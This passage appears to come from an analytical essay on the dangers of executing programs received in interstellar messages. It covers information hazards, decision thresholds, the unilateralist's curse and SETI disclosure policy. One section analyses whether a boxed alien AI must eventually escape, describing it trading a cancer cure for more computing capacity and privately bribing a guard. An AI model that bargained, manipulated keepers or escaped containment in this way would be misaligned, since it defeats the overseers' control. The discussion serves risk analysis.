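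Some harmful outputs can be described exactly enough for a machine to block them. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) recalls a cartoon broadcast in Japan in 1997 in which an explosion with flashing light sent 685 children to hospital, although reports mentioned no lasting damage. A monitor could limit flashing, and an interpreter that releases only one still picture prevents it. Bostrom notes that certain geometric patterns can also trigger seizures, so the recipients might check the picture for those too. But such rules cover only the kinds of harm that people already know about.

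### What a perfect decider would leave open

Suppose undecidability were no obstacle, and the recipients had a machine that could correctly answer any question about what a program will do. If they received a program that draws one black-and-white picture of a million dots, the machine could give them the colour of every dot. They could also find this out by running the program inside an interpreter with strict limits. Either way, they would have the picture, but they might not know what it meant, and they still wouldn't know whether people would be better off for having seen it.

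A defender of the computability argument could reply that people and institutions are physical systems too, so a large enough simulation could include them. "This picture leads to disaster" would then be a claim about what the simulation does, and the perfect machine could determine whether it is true. But somebody would first have to describe the Earth in enough detail and decide which outcomes count as disasters. A definition of harm requires both that model and those values, and no analysis of the received program can supply them.

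So undecidability isn't what prevents the recipients from certifying that a message is true or that knowing it does no damage. One could still argue that such a certificate is impossible because nobody can foresee the effects of new knowledge. This argument is plausible, but it isn't specific to programs. It applies just as well to the plain-text encyclopedia that Hippke and Learned recommend for humanity's own transmissions.

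Proofs and limits don't amount to decontamination. An interpreter can guarantee that one run delivers at most 1,000,000 bits, but a short message can still be dangerous. Hippke and Learned give the example "We will make your sun go supernova tomorrow", which they expect could cause widespread panic whether or not it was true. At eight bits per character, its 43 characters take 344 bits, so a picture of 1,000,000 bits could hold it about 2,900 times. The limit does rule out some things, such as a large artificial intelligence arriving in a single picture, but there is no amount of information below which harm is impossible.

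### Static content and the risk of misreading

A message with only static content gives its recipients no program to run, but its meaning can be just as harmful as a program's output. Hippke and Learned mention threats, and add that a longer text might demoralize its readers.

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading *true* information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His examples of dangerous data are a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon and the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The blueprint is more likely to come from another star, since physics is the same everywhere and the senders would probably know nothing about Earth's biology. A general idea can be dangerous even without the details. Bostrom points out that merely learning that a nuclear bomb is possible can help a capable group build one.

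Garrett considers this kind of classification more proportionate than leaving a message unread. But he also worries that recipients could misunderstand a harmless message and act on their mistake. This danger lies largely outside Bostrom's definition because it involves a false belief, and it can arise without any fault in the senders or the message.

A message might, for example, list a thousand mixtures of chemicals, with one of two marks beside each. The recipients could conclude that the marks mean "useful" and "useless" when they actually mean "explodes" and "does not explode". Both readings fit every line, so nothing in the list would expose the error, whereas a wrong guess in the arithmetical part of a primer soon produces a false equation. Garrett notes that even a genuine message may have more than one coherent interpretation.

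Recipients can test some interpretations by experiment. With the chemicals, they could start with tiny amounts behind a blast shield. Garrett warns that testing a message's claims against nature could take years, as with a claim that a material stays stable for decades or that a treatment has no late effects. Meanwhile, states and companies would compete to profit from the message, and Garrett expects this competition to reward speed over care.

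Correctly decoded advice from aliens could also harm people who skip the tests because they assume that an older civilization must know best. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which someone who believes that a certain scripture is always right learns that it tells people to drink sea water. The information is true, since the scripture does contain that instruction, but it harms him because he trusts the source.

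Static content is still easier to judge in one respect than a program that converses with its readers. Its text is fixed, so chemists, historians and cryptographers can examine it for as long as they like before anyone acts on it. An artificial intelligence writes new text in reply to each question, so the experts would have to start again with every answer.

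## Declining to run the program, and how sure one must be

Undecidability limits what the recipients can find out about a program, but it does not by itself put anyone in danger. If they can't find out enough to certify the program, they can decline to run it.

This reply is correct, but recipients who refuse every program they are not completely sure of will also refuse the good ones. And a refusal protects people only if everyone else who has the message refuses too.

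### What Hippke and Learned recommend

Hippke and Learned advise destroying complex messages only in "the risk averse case", meaning when the recipients will accept no chance of catastrophe. They judge the risk to be very small, though not zero, and the potential benefit to be very large, so they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message.

They describe the choice as either destroying a complex message or taking the risk. But the recipients could also keep the message without running it, read any static parts, and wait for better methods of checking the rest. Destroying the only copy would end any chance of using it.

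Destruction has one advantage over storage, since nobody can later steal the copy or change the policy. Hippke and Learned give reasons to expect pressure for a change. Whistle-blowers might reveal that the government has an alien AI, a cult might form around its promises, and a democratic government might find that most voters want it released. If the transmitter repeats the message, however, destroying a copy achieves little, because anyone with a suitable receiver can record another. Hippke and Learned accept that containment might be possible only if the message arrives once and in one place.

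### How much certainty to ask for

Suppose that running a program has a probability p of causing a harm of size L, and otherwise brings a benefit of size B, both measured against leaving it switched off. On average, running it is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)\,B > p\,L, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If the harm would be a million times as large as the benefit, running the program is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below about one in a million. This is a strict standard, but some programs could meet it. Demanding certainty means requiring a probability of exactly zero, which is necessary only if the harm counts as infinitely bad.

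Refusing a message could also lead to extinction. Turchin points out that the message might warn of an experiment that has destroyed other civilizations, which may be very unlikely but is possible. If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, so that any chance of it is unacceptable, then running the program and refusing it are both unacceptable. The recipients have to compare the chances of extinction, even if they can only guess at them.

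Turchin makes such a comparison for a civilization that has only a 1% chance of surviving on its own. If an alien program has a 50% chance of saving it and a 50% chance of destroying it, running the program makes survival 50 times more likely. For a civilization with a 90% chance of surviving, the same program would lower that chance to 50%. The arithmetic is right, but the recipients would know neither their own chance of survival nor the program's odds, and a hostile sender would want them to think they were doomed. Turchin's own list of baits includes a false warning that an enemy is about to attack.

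Turchin also reports Penny's argument that there is no reason not to listen for signals, because nobody can determine the probability that listening will cause harm. This is unconvincing as it stands, because the probability might still be large, and not knowing it is no evidence that the risk is worth taking.

The most familiar objection to demanding certainty is that the same theorems apply to ordinary software, which people run every day without a proof that it is safe. If the lack of a general checker were enough reason to refuse a program, people would have to give up nearly all the software they use.

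A defender of the stricter standard can answer that ordinary software has known makers, who may lose customers or end up in court if it causes harm, and that the damage is usually limited to money or data. No court can reach the senders of an interstellar message, and the worst outcome might be human extinction.

This is a good reason to be much more careful with a received program. But it depends on who made the program and what could go wrong, not on the theorems, which apply equally to a program from a trusted friend that most people would run. The recipients can also reduce some of the stakes. Web browsers run code from strangers whenever they open a page, but they restrict what the code can reach. Similarly, a received program that can only draw one picture puts less at risk than one that controls a power station. The defender's answer is strongest for an alien intelligence that people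 consult about important matters, because the recipients can't reduce those stakes without losing most of the benefit.

Cooper compares the risk of searching for signals to that of crossing a road, which is reasonably safe for people who take care. This is a fair reply to anyone who insists on zero risk, but it doesn't show how large this risk is, because people have crossed roads billions of times and nobody has ever run an alien program.

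### Whether escape is only a matter of time

Hippke and Learned argue that if an alien AI has a non-zero chance of escaping in any single period, it will eventually escape. They imagine it running on a computer in a box on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. The AI offers its keepers a cure for cancer and asks for 10% more computing capacity in return. Once the keepers accept, they are trading with it and have no obvious point at which to stop. The AI might also make a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying.

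Garrett has a similar worry. In January 2026 he told Cooper that the concern about harmful messages is "legitimate". He thought it might be possible to study a downloaded program in quarantine, with no network connection, but that there would probably always be some risk of an outside connection.

Whether a risk that never disappears must eventually lead to escape depends on how it changes over time. Let p₁ be the chance of escape in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second year if the AI has not escaped before then, and so on. The chance that it escapes within n years is

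$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

The table gives the result for three cases, all of which start at 0.1% in the first year.

| Chance of escape in each year | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | certain |
| 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 0.52% | 0.75% | certain |
| Halves every year | just under 0.2% | just under 0.2% | just under 0.2% |

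In the last case the chance is above zero every year, yet the AI will probably never escape. The yearly chance starts at 0.1% and halves each year, so the chance that the AI ever escapes can't be greater than the sum of the yearly chances, which is 0.2%. Hippke and Learned's claim is therefore false as a general statement. It holds if the yearly chance never falls below some fixed level, such as 0.1%.

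More exactly, if no single year makes escape certain, eventual escape is certain when the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. The middle case meets this condition, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but so slowly that the chance of escape would not reach 50% for more than 10^300 years. So an escape that is mathematically certain may still be of no practical interest.

Nobody knows which pattern a real experiment would follow. The yearly chance might fall as the keepers find and repair weaknesses. It might instead rise, because the AI would learn more about its keepers, who might grow careless after years without an incident. Hippke and Learned's story of a growing public movement for release also suggests a rising risk.

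The keepers could also plan to switch the machine off after a fixed period. If the risk of escape is 0.1% a year, a ten-year experiment has about a 1% chance of ending in escape. Most people would still find a 1% chance of extinction far too high, so the keepers would need a much safer prison. But the problem would then be the size of the risk over those ten years, which the argument that escape is inevitable doesn't address.

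The same formula applies to many machines as well as many years. If a thousand groups each run the AI for one year, with an independent 0.1% chance of escape at each site, the chance of at least one escape is again 63%. A careful group can limit how long it runs the program, but it can't limit how many other groups run it.

### One party can run what the others refuse

If a message arrives repeatedly, everyone who records it has to decline. Suppose that n parties decide independently, and that each has a chance q of running the program. The chance that at least one of them does is

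$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If q is 1%, this comes to about 10% for 10 parties, 63% for 100 and more than 99.99% for 1,000. Turchin expects that if tens of thousands of people had the program, somebody would run it out of curiosity, even if the message offered no reward.

Real decisions would not be independent. A clear public warning might dissuade nearly everyone at once, which would make the total risk smaller than the formula suggests. Rivalry would make it larger. Turchin imagines that one country has received a message and promises not to run the program it contains. Other countries can't be sure it will keep its word, so they hurry to get the message themselves. A sender could encourage this by promising power over everyone else to whoever runs the program first.

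The problem remains even if everyone who receives the program means well. Turchin cites Nick Bostrom's work on the "unilateralist's curse", which concerns cases where any member of a group can act alone. Suppose twenty research teams all want what is best for humanity, running the program would be a mistake, and each team has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is a good idea. The chance that at least one team runs it is 64%. The team that errs most on the side of optimism effectively decides for all of them. A team that is alone in wanting to run the program should therefore treat the others' refusal as evidence that its own judgment is wrong.

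### How many parties could receive the message

In *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*, Wisian (2020), a geophysicist and retired US Air Force general, argues that sending and receiving interstellar signals takes large facilities with specialised staff. Wisian supposes for the sake of argument that the world has about a dozen, far fewer than the sites the American-led coalition chose to attack in Iraq. A superpower might therefore think it could keep its own access and destroy everyone else's facilities, and the attempt could start a war.

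Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, reply that large telescopes are expensive because they can observe almost any part of the sky at a huge range of frequencies. Someone who already knows where a signal comes from needs much less:

- a dish that can follow one part of the sky;
- a receiver for one narrow band of frequencies;
- if the signal is weak, several dishes working together, such as those built to communicate with satellites.

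The estimated cost is between tens of thousands and a few million dollars. The work would look just like ordinary astronomy or satellite communication, so a government could hardly stop it without shutting down both.

This reply is strong if the signal's content is as easy to pick up as the signal itself. But Garrett notes that a strong, simple signal might come with a much weaker one that only deeper observations would reveal. If the program is in the weaker signal, many observatories could confirm that the senders exist, but only the largest could record the program. Wisian's small number might then be roughly right for a few years, until other countries built bigger receivers.

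### What the 2026 Declaration covers

SETI's own rules favour sharing. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' updated *Declaration of Principles* (2026), researchers who confirm a detection should promptly report it to the public, other scientists and the Secretary General of the United Nations. They should include the underlying data and any information content they have found, share their methods and code, and store the data in at least two repositories in different places. More than 350 researchers and practitioners took part in the update, the first major revision in over 15 years, according to an Academy press release (2026).

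Discoverers don't have to disclose anything until they have confirmed the signal, so a small group could have the message to itself for a while. But confirmation should ideally involve several facilities and more than one organisation, so even a discoverer who wanted to keep the message secret would have to tell others where to point their telescopes before being sure that it was a message.

The Declaration has no rule about running a received program. Garrett told Cooper that it does not expressly address the risk of a harmful message, but that its archiving instructions indirectly reduce that risk somewhat. This seems to overstate the benefit of archiving. Secure archives protect the data from loss and tampering, but an intact copy of a harmful program is more likely to work than a damaged one.

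The rule about replies is much stricter. Researchers should send none until international consultations, through the United Nations and similar bodies, have decided whether to answer and what to say. If the senders were 50 light-years away, their response to a reply could not arrive for a century. A received program could take effect within seconds, so the case for consultation before anyone runs it is at least as strong. The Academy plans to supplement the Declaration with best-practice guidelines, which could include such a rule.

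In 2018 Turchin proposed a rule that nobody should run a program or build a device described in a message. This would still allow all the data to be published, but it would bind only those who chose to follow it. Wisian and the anthropologist John Traphagan argue in *Space Policy* that governments often ignore even international law when they think vital interests are at stake. They doubt that governments would care at all about a protocol written by scientists.

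### Secrecy or openness

Because a rule against running the program might fail, Turchin would also limit who has it. The discoverers would tell only a small group of trustees where the signal came from. They would not publish the full content or store it on any computer connected to the internet. If the message turned out to be dangerous, governments would ban downloading it and use a satellite to jam the signal.

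Wright and colleagues doubt that secrecy could last. Spies obtained the secrets of nuclear weapons within a few years, although governments guarded them closely. Most searches for alien signals are collaborations between universities, private donors and observatories in several countries, so they would be harder to guard. Strict security could also convince outsiders that astronomers had found something important, and so provoke the spying and conflict it was meant to prevent.

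They recommend full sharing instead, possibly under binding rules. One precedent is ITER, the international fusion project, whose members include the United States and China. Its treaty gives every member equal rights to the intellectual property the project produces. Wisian's proposals partly overlap with this recommendation, despite their dispute. Wisian and Traphagan's article recommends tighter security at observatories, but Wisian also wants international facilities that send their data to all partner countries over links that no single country could cut.

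Garrett agrees with Wright and colleagues that secrecy carries greater risks than disclosure and that openness should remain the default. But he points out that their case was mostly about who could control a conversation with the senders. If the message itself contains valuable knowledge, many parties can receive the same data and compete to be the first to decode and use it, without needing to control the channel.

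Companies could join this competition as well as states. Some already have the computing power, AI systems and even ground station networks they would need, and they would have no obligation to reveal what they found. Garrett mentions that even the mock message of A Sign in Space attracted commercial interest, which the organisers took steps to pre-empt. If the message were a program, a company could gain time by running it unchecked.

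Garrett also worries that publication is irreversible, and that people may have to decide whether to publish before they understand what they have. But the decision may come too late to matter. Researchers would probably recognise first some structure in the signal, then a stream of symbols, and only later a meaning. By the time anyone knew that the message contained a program, the data, or at least the directions for recording it, would probably be public. Garrett gives the example of blc1, a candidate signal that reached the press while researchers were still analysing it and that turned out to be radio interference.

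The case for secrecy is strongest when a message arrives only once, at one observatory. The discoverers may then have the only copy, and publishing it would create a danger. If the signal repeats, secrecy can at best delay the danger, which is useful only if people spend the time preparing.

Secrecy also tends to leave the message with those who have the most resources and the strongest rivalries. Having fewer recipients doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. As an invented example, if ten governments each independently have a 10% chance of running the program, the chance that at least one runs it is 65%. For a thousand research groups with a 0.1% chance each, it is 63%.

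Openness can't stop anyone from running the program either, but it lets many more people look for hidden sabotage and warn the rest. Researchers could publish a well-tested interpreter with strict limits alongside the data, so the safest way to run the program would also be the easiest. This would probably satisfy most people who were merely curious, but it would not restrain a government or company that wanted more from the program than the limits allowed.
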